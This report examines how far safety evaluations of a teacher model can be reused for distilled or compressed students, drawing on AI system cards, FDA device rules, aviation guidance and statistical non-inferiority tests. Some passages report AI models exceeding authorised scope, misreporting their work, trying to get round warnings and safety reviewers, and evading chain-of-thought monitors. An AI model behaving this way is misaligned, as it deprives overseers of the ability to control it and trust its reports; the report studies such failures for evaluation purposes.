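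OpenAI ran safety tests on Terra itself, although it published the results as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum has sections on refusals, prompt injection, deception and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It also includes a test of whether Terra would exploit a decoy weakness when it got stuck on a difficult hacking problem. The updated versions covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from earlier in October, went through a similar set of tests.

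In November, OpenAI reviewed the larger and smaller models together. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both Astra and Sol and includes capability assessments in all three fields of the Preparedness Framework. A joint review may be the most economical option when a company releases a teacher and student together, since the evaluators and test equipment are already in place.

### GPT-6.1 Sol and the larger model that OpenAI withheld

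In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of its largest model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, citing the news agency AFP. The next day, OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

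This raises the question of whether a larger model's failed review should count against a smaller relative, the reverse of the usual question about inheritance. OpenAI evidently decided that the failed review didn't rule out releasing Sol. The company published Sol's results on the kinds of behaviour that had caused the larger model's problems, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives some of the figures. The Astra in this table is apparently the released GPT-6 Astra, not the withheld GPT-6.1 version.

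| Test | GPT-6 Sol (%) | GPT-6.1 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Attempts to get round a warning | 64.4 | 23.5 | 17.4 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was much better than the model it replaced and somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported that it failed less often than GPT-6 Sol to obey explicit restrictions and to admit that a search tool was broken. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reports that OpenAI saw no attempts by the model to bypass an automated safety reviewer.

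These are the right properties to test after a failure like GPT-6.1 Astra's, but there is no comparison with the withheld model itself. Without its figures, outsiders can't tell whether Sol has a milder form of the same faults or none of them. GPT-6 Astra is also a disputed standard. OpenAI found it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal coding tasks. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that, in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra departed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

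How much GPT-6.1 Astra's failure should count in judging GPT-6.1 Sol depends on how the two models are related, which can't be determined from their shared version number. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* calls the model "an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol", which is compatible with several ways of training it. If OpenAI had trained Sol on Astra's outputs, Astra's faults would be a serious warning about Sol, because student models in experiments have picked up a teacher's habits from harmless-looking data. The warning would be weaker if the two models shared only some training methods. If Sol was trained without Astra's outputs or methods, Astra's failure would be very little evidence about Sol.

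Whether a smaller model is acceptable also depends on why the larger one failed. If a company withholds a model because it is too good at designing pathogens, a much weaker relative may be acceptable. But GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its propensities, and lower capability doesn't remove a bad propensity. OpenAI's decision to release Sol is defensible because the company tested Sol's own behaviour, but a full account would have explained how the two 6.1 models were related.

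### METR's template for a company procedure

None of these companies has to follow the others' procedures, and a smaller developer may have none of its own. Such a developer could adapt METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written as if by an imaginary developer. It turns the EU Code's comparison with a safe reference model into steps that a company can assign to its staff.

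The process begins during training, when the developer runs light tests, possibly automated, each time effective compute doubles and after each phase of post-training, the stage in which most fine-tuning takes place. It also runs them before giving the model new tools or letting more teams use it. Alder, the invented company that repaired its pruned model by distillation, would therefore test the student as soon as it finished the repair, well before deciding whether to release it.

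Before release, the developer makes the Code's comparison for each systemic risk. If the new model passes, the template permits simpler reports, less outside evaluation, and lighter evaluations to confirm that the model "remains within established bounds". The developer revises its decision if new information emerges.

Under a later passage, the developer repeats the full assessment after any material change in capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances, which is a broader trigger than the companies' own rules set. A student that refused far fewer requests than its teacher should therefore need a new assessment. But the developer might not notice the difference, because the template's quick comparison, like the Code's, doesn't require a refusal test. A company could add a refusal test to the checks after each training phase.

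The template is also looser than the Code because it allows a company to reduce "post-market monitoring" for a model that passes the comparison. This probably refers to the requirement to give outside evaluators access, which the Code waives for such a model. But a company could read it as permission to monitor its own model less closely, which the Code doesn't give. METR warns that the draft template may not fully adhere to the Code and doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

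As one safeguard, METR suggests that a service whose model is dangerously good at hacking could send cyber requests from unverified users to a weaker model. A distilled student would be a natural choice because it is cheap and the company already knows it. The teacher's safeguards would then depend partly on the student being weak, so a mistaken claim that it was weak would undermine the protection on both models. GPT-6.1 Terra would be unsuitable despite its low price, because it is also at the Critical level.

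### Why the same safeguards can work differently

Developers have a reasonable case for not repeating every safety test on a smaller model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated coding work with more than 54,000 tasks and had internal and external testers try to jailbreak the model. Doing all of this for every cheaper model would take up the time of evaluators, who are scarce. A company that runs a student model behind the teacher's filters may also be able to reuse much of what it knows about how those filters fail.

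Several of Astra's protections depend on the model as well as on the systems around it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If OpenAI used the same account checks with a student model that lacked similar training, the checks would still identify those users, but the student might answer them as it answers everyone else. OpenAI can keep this protection in a smaller model only by training that model to apply it and testing the result.

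A developer also can't assume that monitoring will work as well on a student as on its teacher, because the student's reasoning may be shorter or differently worded. OpenAI's monitors check a model's reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, so they work better on a model that writes down what it intends to do. They can work less well on a new flagship than on the old one. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to.

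The figures for the GPT-6 models suggest that such differences can be large. GPT-6 Sol tried to get round warnings 64.4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 17.4%, so a prediction of the smaller model's rate based on the larger one's would have been wrong by a factor of almost four. In the stress test of computer use, it would have been wrong by a factor of about seven. OpenAI designed its tests to be difficult, and the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

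A smaller model can also behave better than a larger one. In Anthropic's automated alignment tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved less often than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. A developer therefore can't estimate a smaller model's behaviour by applying a fixed penalty to the larger model's score, because it doesn't know in advance whether the smaller model will be worse.

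## How medical and aviation regulators treat a model derived from an approved one

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much of a review to repeat for a smaller model, but companies that sell medical software or aircraft equipment must satisfy a public regulator. Regulators in both fields have procedures for a product that closely resembles an approved one, but the new product doesn't automatically inherit the approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to allowing this, because a company can show that a new device is safe mainly by comparing it with one already on the market.

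### Substantial equivalence

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. Most devices in Class III, the strictest, require premarket approval, for which the company must show independently that the device is safe and effective. A new device falls into Class III by default, but its maker can usually avoid this by filing a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after a section of the statute, that asks the FDA to find the device "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. About 98% of devices that need review before sale take this route, according to *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), which defends the system.

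The FDA explains how it makes the decision in *The 510(k) Program* (2014). Its reviewers work through a series of questions:

1. Is there a suitable device to compare with? This device, the predicate, can be one that was on sale before 28 May 1976, one that the FDA has moved out of Class III, or one that itself came through the 510(k) route.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, the new device fails.
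3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, the new device passes.
4. If they differ, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the new device fails.
5. If they don't, are the company's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

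The fourth question concerns the kind of risk, not its size. In one of the FDA's examples, hospitals use bacterial spores to check that a steriliser works. With the older product, a signal means that some bacteria have survived. The newer product uses genetically engineered spores, and its signal comes from an enzyme encoded by the added DNA. Surviving bacteria that carry too little of that DNA give no signal, so the product could wrongly indicate that the equipment is sterile. The new product is not equivalent because the older one did not raise this problem.

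A knee implant with a new coating, by contrast, passes the fourth question and moves on to testing. The FDA would ask whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed, just as it would for the predicate's coating. The FDA says it rarely rejects a device at the fourth question.

The FDA relies partly on its earlier finding that the predicate device was safe and effective, and it asks for more evidence the more the new device differs from it in ways that could affect safety. An AI developer that shortens a student model's review because of the teacher's results is doing something similar. But for devices, the FDA makes the decision, and the company can't sell the device until the agency has cleared it.

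The rule against "split predicates" would also matter for distilled models. A company can't match its product's intended use to one device and its technology to another that has a different use. A student model often derives from two others, the teacher and the model it started from. If the teacher reads X-rays and the starting model is a cleared program for photographs of skin, the company couldn't cite the teacher for the student's purpose and the skin program for its design. It would need a single predicate for both comparisons.

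Second, it is sometimes better to compare both the new device and its predicate with an accurate reference than to compare them only with each other. In the FDA's example of a home blood glucose meter, the company compares the new meter's readings with those of an accurate laboratory instrument, then checks whether they match as well as the predicate's readings do. For a distilled classifier, this would mean comparing both the student's and the teacher's outputs with the correct diagnoses. Measuring only how often the student agrees with the teacher would count the teacher's mistakes as correct answers.

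### When a software change needs a new submission

A company that changes its own cleared device needs a new 510(k) only if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, or if the intended use changes in a major way. The FDA provides a flowchart for applying this rule in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which it still listed as final guidance in June 2026.

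A change probably needs no submission if its only purpose is to strengthen cybersecurity or to restore the device to its cleared specification, and it has no other effect. Otherwise, the company probably has to submit if the change does any of the following:

- creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control
- requires a new or altered protection against such harm
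- could significantly affect clinical performance related to the intended use

In two of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer wants to speed up a laboratory analyser. The manufacturer needs a new submission for a 20% gain from shortening the chemical reaction, because that could change the test results, but not for a 5% gain from moving the samples to the instrument more quickly. Distillation is more like shortening the reaction, since it changes the part of the software that produces the result.

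Two warnings in the guidance seem to apply to distillation, although the guidance doesn't mention it. The FDA tells companies to look carefully at software changes that support a new hardware platform. It also says that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a submission "even with the same performance claims and risk profile", because it may affect performance indirectly. A student model with a new design and new weights looks more like a complete rewrite than a repair.

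If a company's risk assessment concludes that a change to a device could significantly affect safety, the company must make a new submission even if the changed device then passes all its routine tests. If the company has decided not to submit, an unexpected test result means it has to reconsider. Evidence that a student model performs as well as its teacher would therefore belong in the new submission and couldn't replace it.

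The company makes the initial decision itself, much as a signatory to the EU's Code of Practice does. If it decides not to submit, it must record the change and give the records to an FDA investigator on request. Only a company changing its own device has this option. An outsider that distils a cleared classifier and sells the student is introducing a device for the first time, and needs its own 510(k) unless that type of device is exempt.

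### Approving a change in advance

AI developers retrain their models often, and a new submission each time would be slow. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve certain changes before a company makes them, through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued that August. It describes the same three parts of a plan as the FDA's edition of December 2024:

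- The description of modifications specifies the changes that the company intends to make and how the changed device should perform.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria that the company fixes in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

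The company submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. Under the 2024 edition, the agency's finding of equivalence or safety has to cover each planned change. The company can make those changes without another submission if it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and a company that departs from the plan generally breaks the law by selling the device. A company can drop a planned change without penalty.

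A teacher's clearance could cover its student under such a plan. The FDA would have considered this particular change beforehand and made its permission depend on tests that the student itself must pass, rather than on the student's descent from the teacher.

The 2024 edition recommends testing a model on data that wasn't used to train it, generally from different sites. A developer using distillation would be wise to keep the test data out of the teacher's training too. If the teacher was trained on the test images, its outputs could pass information about them to the student and inflate the student's score.

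If a device has been changed under a plan, another company that uses it as a predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before the changes. The changed version can also serve as a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### A classifier on a portable scanner

Suppose a company called Cedar sells a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The FDA has cleared it for adults in hospital, where it runs on a central server. Cedar distils it into a small classifier that runs inside a portable scanner, so staff can get a result at the bedside.

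Cedar almost certainly needs a new 510(k) if it has no change control plan. The student might miss some collapsed lungs that the teacher finds, and a missed one can kill a patient. In a similar example from the FDA, a company changes the algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care. The change affects how many it detects, so the company has to submit a new 510(k).

Cedar can use its original classifier as the predicate. The intended use seems to be the same as long as the scanner is used on adults in hospital. If Cedar wanted to sell it for children or home use, the FDA would look more closely, because changes in patients or setting are among those it considers more likely to create a new intended use.

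The student's technology is different, but it probably doesn't raise different questions. Reviewers would ask how often each classifier misses a collapsed lung and how often it reports one that isn't there. The decision would then depend on the test results. Cedar tests both models on 400 X-rays in which specialists have confirmed a collapsed lung.

| Patient's position | X-rays | Found by teacher | Found by student |
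|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 320 | 306 (95.6%) | 310 (96.9%) |
| Lying down | 80 | 70 (87.5%) | 62 (77.5%) |
| All | 400 | 376 (94.0%) | 372 (93.0%) |

The teacher and student differ by only one percentage point overall, but the student is 10 points worse on X-rays of patients who are too ill to stand, and staff use portable scanners largely for those patients. If 80% of the scanner's patients were lying down, the student would find about 81% of collapsed lungs and the teacher about 89%. A test set that suited the teacher can therefore give a misleading result for the student, even though the medical task is the same.

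Cedar's original submission could have included a change control plan that allowed it to replace the classifier with a smaller one, trained on the original's answers, for one named scanner. The acceptance criteria might have required the replacement to find at least 92% of all collapsed lungs and at least 85% of those in patients lying down. This student would meet the first criterion but fail the second, so Cedar couldn't release it under that plan, though it could have under a plan with only the first criterion.

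The plan would also need a rule about repeated attempts. If Cedar trained 20 students and tested them all on the same 80 X-rays, one might pass by luck.

The guidance leaves several decisions to Cedar and the FDA's reviewers. The 2017 flowchart gives no figure for a "significant" effect on performance, so it's unclear whether a student that was one point worse for every kind of patient would need a submission. It also doesn't specify whether distillation counts as a complete rewrite. The FDA wrote in the 2024 edition that it wasn't giving a complete list of changes suitable for a plan, and it encouraged companies to discuss plans with its reviewers before submitting them. Cedar would have good reason to do so for a plan that replaces one network with another of a different design.

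Suppose instead that a second company had bought Cedar's program and trained its own classifier on the answers. It could still name Cedar's classifier as its predicate, since the FDA accepts any legally marketed device in Class I or II. The EU Code would normally prevent this comparison because the second company couldn't see inside Cedar's model. The FDA can be more flexible partly because its reviewers can consult the agency's files on the predicate. The second company would still have to describe the predicate's technology well enough for a comparison, which might be difficult if it had seen only the answers.

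### The trained model and the model on board

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between the trained model, which is the result of training, and the inference model, which runs on the aircraft. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983, which the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been developing together, makes the same distinction.

The trained model and the version on board can behave differently because developers usually have to adapt the model to the aircraft's computer. They may convert it to another format or optimise it, for example by quantising its weights. A network that recognises runways might use 32-bit numbers during training and 8-bit numbers on board. Most of its answers would stay the same, but it might miss a runway in an image where it had only just recognised one before.

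The developer therefore has to assess how conversion and optimisation affect the model's behaviour and verify the version that will fly. Evidence about the trained model remains useful to the extent that the developer can show the relevant properties survived the change. This is stricter than Meta's approach to the quantised versions of Muse Glimmer, for which it published average accuracy on common benchmarks.

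Distillation is hard to place in this scheme. Like optimisation, it is often used to fit a model onto a small computer, but it sets the student's weights through training, whereas conversion and quantisation start from finished weights. It seems more natural to treat the student as a new trained model and the teacher's answers as part of its training data. The developer would then have to justify the data and the training, test the student, and verify it again after converting it for the aircraft.

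A developer might prefer to call distillation an optimisation, because it would then only have to show that the student kept the teacher's properties. That could be hard if the student's weights are unrelated to the teacher's, because engineers would have no edits to examine. A pruned and repaired student like Bielik-Minitron-7B is an intermediate case, and a developer would benefit from agreeing its status with the authority before training begins.

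### Chains of predicates

Critics of the 510(k) system object that small differences can accumulate. A device cleared by comparison with an earlier one can serve as the predicate for a third, and the third for a fourth. The FDA might reasonably accept each step even though it would have rejected the last device in a direct comparison with the first.

For example, if Cedar's original classifier detects 94% of collapsed lungs, the FDA might accept a student that detects 92.5%. A still smaller student might then detect 91%, and the next 89.5%. Each is only 1.5 points worse than its predicate, but the last misses 10.5% of collapsed lungs, compared with 6% for the original.

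The best-known case is metal-on-metal hip implants, in which both the ball and the socket are metal. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, cites them as a case in which people didn't fully appreciate how new versions of a device differed from earlier ones, and writes that such failures can be disastrous for patients. The case shows that the problem is real, but not how common it is. Hip implants can take years to fail inside the body, whereas a classifier's mistakes are easier to find before release if the company tests it on the right patients.

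Several FDA rules limit the accumulation:

- A company changing its own device has to compare each new version with the one that the FDA last cleared, not with the version immediately before it. Ten small updates therefore count together.
- Changes made under a change control plan don't alter the predicate until the FDA has cleared the changed device again.
- A company can't use a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market, or one that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded.
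- A difference that raises a new kind of safety question ends the comparison altogether.

None of these rules requires a comparison with the first device in the chain. After a new clearance, the company measures later changes against the newly cleared version, so the earlier differences no longer count. In a later draft guidance on 510(k) submissions, the FDA said it wanted to make its reviews more predictable, consistent and transparent, but wasn't proposing to change how it evaluates substantial equivalence.

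The FDA's strongest answer is that its reviewers consider safety and effectiveness in every comparison, not only resemblance, and typically ask for performance data when the technology differs. That should catch a large decline at any single step, but it doesn't limit the total decline. A company can set a limit itself, because it may choose an older predicate if that device is still eligible. Cedar could compare every student with the original classifier, or write a fixed minimum of 92% into its plan. Either would stop the decline in the example before the third student.

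This matters more for distillation than for most devices because a developer can produce a new generation of student models in days. The EU Code's comparison is vulnerable to the same drift.

### Why the comparison is harder for a general-purpose model

Cedar's comparison is possible because its classifier performs one task. The FDA determines a device's intended use from the company's proposed labelling, and reviewers can then assess how well the new device performs that task. The intended use also defines the range of inputs. Cedar's classifier receives chest X-rays of adults from particular scanners, so testers can collect a sample that resembles the X-rays it will receive in use. Specialists can also establish the correct answer for each X-ray without relying on either model.

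A general-purpose model has no comparable limit on its use. The FDA does clear some tools for general use. For example, a company can get a scalpel cleared for cutting tissue without listing every operation in which a surgeon might use it. But clearance for a general use doesn't always cover a specific one. A device cleared for destroying heart tissue needed full premarket approval before its maker could sell it to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That treatment requires a complex pattern of scars in the heart, which poses risks that reviewers hadn't considered when they cleared the device.

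Under similar rules, Google DeepMind would probably have had to justify adding agentic work to Flash-Lite's uses in 2026. The distinction would be hard to apply to most language models, though, because their developers recommend them for both simple and agentic tasks from the start.

The range of inputs is also much harder to define for a language model, which can receive almost any text. Some users deliberately look for requests that get past its refusals, whereas patients don't try to produce X-rays that will fool Cedar's classifier. Average performance on typical inputs is therefore a reasonable summary for the classifier, but it can conceal a weakness in a language model that an attacker could find and use repeatedly.

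Testers can only partly measure such a model's error. They can check whether it solved a mathematics problem or broke into a practice network, but whether an answer gives meaningful help to someone planning an attack is often a matter of judgement, which researchers frequently leave to another AI model. A score for dangerous capability also depends on how much computation and effort the testers used, as in OpenAI's study of distilled cyber skills, while an X-ray classifier's score usually doesn't.

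A developer can regain some of these advantages by restricting the product. If it offers a student only as a translation service and blocks all other uses, testers can collect typical documents, have translators judge the results and compare the student with its teacher. The comparison would hold only while those restrictions remained in place. A reviewer could learn very little from it about the student once anyone could download the weights and use them for something else.

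## Tests of whether student and teacher are equivalent

A developer that wants to shorten a student's review needs evidence that the student is equivalent to the teacher, or at least no worse. Possible tests range from comparing two benchmark scores to constructing a mathematical proof. Researchers designed most of them for quantised and pruned models, whose weights come largely from the original. The figures for those models probably understate how much a student from another model family differs from its teacher.

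### Equal benchmark scores

A matching score is the weakest evidence that a student and teacher are equivalent. Suppose each answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, so both score 90%. They may have failed the same 100 questions, or they may have failed entirely different ones, in which case one model is right and the other wrong on 200 questions.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a quantised model and its original. In 145 of them the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they differed on individual questions. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 general-knowledge questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

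A developer usually has both scores already, so comparing them takes almost no extra work, but the comparison requires that both models were scored the same way. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, the model's score on school mathematics rose from 23% to 57%.

A benchmark score covers only what the benchmark measures. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, measured writing quality and refusals in 45 compressed versions of six small models. In nine versions, quality improved or fell by less than two points while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall in refusals was in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, whose main quality score rose by 8 points. A developer that tested safety only when quality dropped by two points or more would have released all nine. Distillation carries the same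 risk for other properties, since *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out that it can change a model's social biases without affecting standard scores.

### Flips and divergence

A finer test compares the two models answer by answer. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring flips, the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They compressed several Llama and Yi models and found that accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

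The changes in the two directions nearly cancel out, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to how narrowly a model prefers its chosen answer. Compression shifts all the probabilities slightly, which is most likely to change the answer when the two leading options are close, and models are more often wrong on those questions. When the researchers compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 4 bits, 13% of its wrong answers changed but only 5% of its right ones. There were fewer wrong answers to begin with, and only some of the changed ones became right, so about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

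A developer can count flips by comparing both models' answers to the same benchmark questions, without running further tests. For safety, the flips that matter are harmful requests that the teacher refused and the student fulfils. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measures the share of requests refused by the original model that the compressed model fulfils. Suppose a teacher and a student each fulfil 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, with no overlap between the two sets. Their harmful compliance rates are equal, but the student fulfils 20 requests that the teacher refused. If the teacher's 20 are about picking locks and the student's are about nerve agents, the student is much more dangerous.

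Some flips are noise, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in the 8-billion-parameter Llama student of DeepSeek-R1, the choice between refusing and complying sometimes depended on the first sentence of the reasoning trace. A developer can estimate the noise by running the teacher twice on the same requests and counting how often it switches between refusing and complying. Flips beyond that number are unlikely to be random. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites work in which compression broke the model's weakest refusals.

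Divergence measures compare the probabilities each model assigns to possible answers, rather than the answers it gives. Dutta and colleagues recommended KL divergence, which many developers already use to train students. Another measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The table compares the two measures on two invented harmful requests, where each model can begin its answer by refusing or by helping.

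| | Teacher refuses | Student refuses | KL divergence | Total variation | Likeliest opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 60% | 45% | 0.05 | 0.15 | Changes to helping |
| Request B | 95% | 80% | 0.09 | 0.15 | Stays refusing |

KL divergence is twice as large for request B, where the most likely opening doesn't change. Counting flips therefore misses the difference between student and teacher on this request. Both refuse if the developer always takes the most likely opening, but many products pick openings at random according to their probabilities, and then the student helps 20% of the time and the teacher 5%.

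Total variation predicts flips well when averaged over a long text. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured both in 802 altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation. KL divergence had no fixed relationship to that share, so KL figures from different models or texts aren't comparable. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different reports, KL divergence was lower for the model that had changed more decisions in 11% of cases, while total variation was lower for that model in 1%.

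Calculating a divergence takes little compute because both models only process existing text. But the developer needs both models' token probabilities and, for the simple version, a shared vocabulary. An outsider who distilled through an API would often have neither.

A distilled student will show many flips and a lot of divergence, as Stanton's image classifiers did. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students never fully matched their teachers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found almost no relationship in language models between how closely a student agreed with its teacher and how well it performed. A large divergence is therefore a reason to look at what changed, but it doesn't by itself mean the student is worse.

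### The non-inferiority test

Approval usually depends on how much worse the student is than the teacher, if at all. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to make the same comparison for a cheaper or gentler treatment. They choose a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. The new treatment passes only if the data make a loss as large as the margin implausible.

For a student's refusals, the developer gives both models harmful requests and counts how many each fulfils. It then calculates the highest increase that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

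```
upper bound = (s − t) + 1.645 · √( s(1 − s)/n + t(1 − t)/n )
```

Here s and t are the student's and teacher's harmful compliance rates, n is the number of requests given to each model, and 1.645 corresponds to one-sided 95% confidence. Suppose the teacher fulfils 2% of requests and the student 3%, and the margin is 2 percentage points.

| Requests per model | Observed increase | Upper bound | Result |
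|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | 2.15 points | Fails |
| 2,000 | 1.0 point | 1.81 points | Passes |

The student behaves the same way in both rows. With 1,000 requests, an increase of more than 2 points is still plausible, so the developer hasn't shown that the student is good enough. An ordinary significance test instead starts from the assumption that the models are equal, so a developer could "pass" by testing too few requests to detect a difference.

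*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a stricter standard of one-sided 97.5% confidence, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96. The student would still barely pass with 2,000 requests, at 1.97 points.

The developer can often manage with fewer requests by giving both models the same ones. The formula then depends on d, the share of requests on which the two models behave differently:

```
upper bound = (s − t) + 1.645 · √( (d − (s − t)²)/n )
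```

If the teacher fulfils 20 of 1,000 requests and the student fulfils 30, including 15 that both fulfil, they differ on 20 requests. The upper bound on the difference between their fulfilment rates is then 1.73 percentage points, and the student passes. If they fulfil none of the same requests, they differ on 50, the bound is 2.16 points, and the student fails. For the same difference in rates, a student that closely resembles its teacher therefore needs fewer test requests to pass.

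Singh gives a formula for the number of questions such a test needs. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a quantised model and its original typically differed on 14% of questions, with one right and the other wrong. Singh calculates that a margin of 2 points then needs 2,164 questions. A margin of 1 point needs four times as many. With these numbers of questions, equally accurate models have an 80% chance of passing a test that only has to rule out a loss. Singh uses them for a two-sided test, which also has to rule out an improvement, and the chance of passing that is closer to 60%.

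A student that is slightly worse than its teacher needs a larger test to have the same chance of passing as one that is equally good. If the true rates are 2% for the teacher and 3% for the student, and the developer tests each model on separate requests, the student has about a 65% chance of passing with 2,000 requests per model. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,000 per model.

The requests also have to be reasonably independent. If a developer writes 100 harmful requests and rewords each one ten times, the results give it much less information than 1,000 different requests would. *Stateful CARS* (2026) reports a test of AI agents with 90 pairs of runs but only 15 distinct tasks. The average difference was zero, but after allowing for the repeated tasks, the researchers couldn't rule out a loss of 10 points, which was their margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts the non-inferiority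 test to grouped data of this kind.

Choosing the margin is the hardest part, and statistics can't settle it. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) follows the example of a trial of shorter and lower-dose antibiotic treatment for children with pneumonia, which used a margin of 8 points. If a teacher fulfils 2% of harmful requests, that margin would allow its student to fulfil almost 10%. Even a 2-point margin would allow the rate to nearly double. A developer might reasonably accept that for insults but not for weapons, so it makes sense to set separate margins for different harms.

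The developer must choose the margin before seeing the results. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had a margin stated in advance. Nobody released the individual answers for the relevant tests either, so a reader couldn't have run the paired calculation.

Automatic judges add another source of error. In Kadadekar's study, two AI judges disagreed on 10% of answers, far more than the 2% or 3% of cases that decide this test. Switching judges didn't change which models Kadadekar considered dangerous, but those models' refusal rates had fallen by at least 11 points. For a difference of 1 point, people should probably check every answer that a judge marks as harmful and a sample of the rest.

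As with the EU Code's comparison, a student can pass and still be unsafe if its teacher is unsafe. Even if a student fulfils none of 300 harmful requests, its true rate of fulfilling them could be about 1%, because a model with that rate would fulfil none of the 300 about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 requests without a failure.

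### Two-sample tests on outputs

Other tests check whether two sets of text came from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one designed for customers who want to know whether a provider has quietly replaced the named model they pay for with a cheaper one.

The customer collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the paid service, and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. The test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates:

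```
distance = average match within set 1 + average match within set 2 − 2 × average match between the sets
```

If the averages within the two sets were 12 and 14 matching positions, and the average between them was 9, the distance would be 8. To find out whether 8 is large, the customer repeatedly mixes all the answers, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance. If random division almost never produces a distance of 8 or more, the answers probably came from different models.

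Gao and colleagues used the test to check 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at less than $1 per check, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. The test could usually detect fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were encyclopedia text. It distinguished most pairs of different models every time, but distinguished two Llama models of different sizes or versions only about three-quarters of the time.

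This sensitivity makes the test a poor basis for approving a student. A student is a different model from its teacher, so it will nearly always fail, even if the two differ only in phrasing. A pass wouldn't prove much either, because the test's default assumption is that the models are the same, and it may have used too few answers to show a difference.

Later tests deal with providers that replace the model only some of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from the service among many answers from a trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for differences in the settings honest providers use. It adjusts for general style, then counts the answers that remain very improbable under the claimed model.

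In the company's experiments, a provider secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. Once all the tests had to tolerate legitimate differences in settings, the two older tests never detected the substitution with 200 requests. API-TAIL detected the main substitute 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of request. In one case it never detected the previous version of the same model, even with 400 requests. So even a test designed to find a minority of unusual answers can miss them when the two models are closely related, as a pruned student and its teacher are.

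Two-sample tests are more useful after a reviewer has tested and approved a student. Customers can then use them to check that a hosting company is serving that student and not a more heavily compressed copy.

### The Joint Research Centre's framework

European officials similarly need to know whether a general-purpose model legally counts as a new one after a company modifies it. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose deciding this partly by how much the model's behaviour has changed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published their outside study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*.

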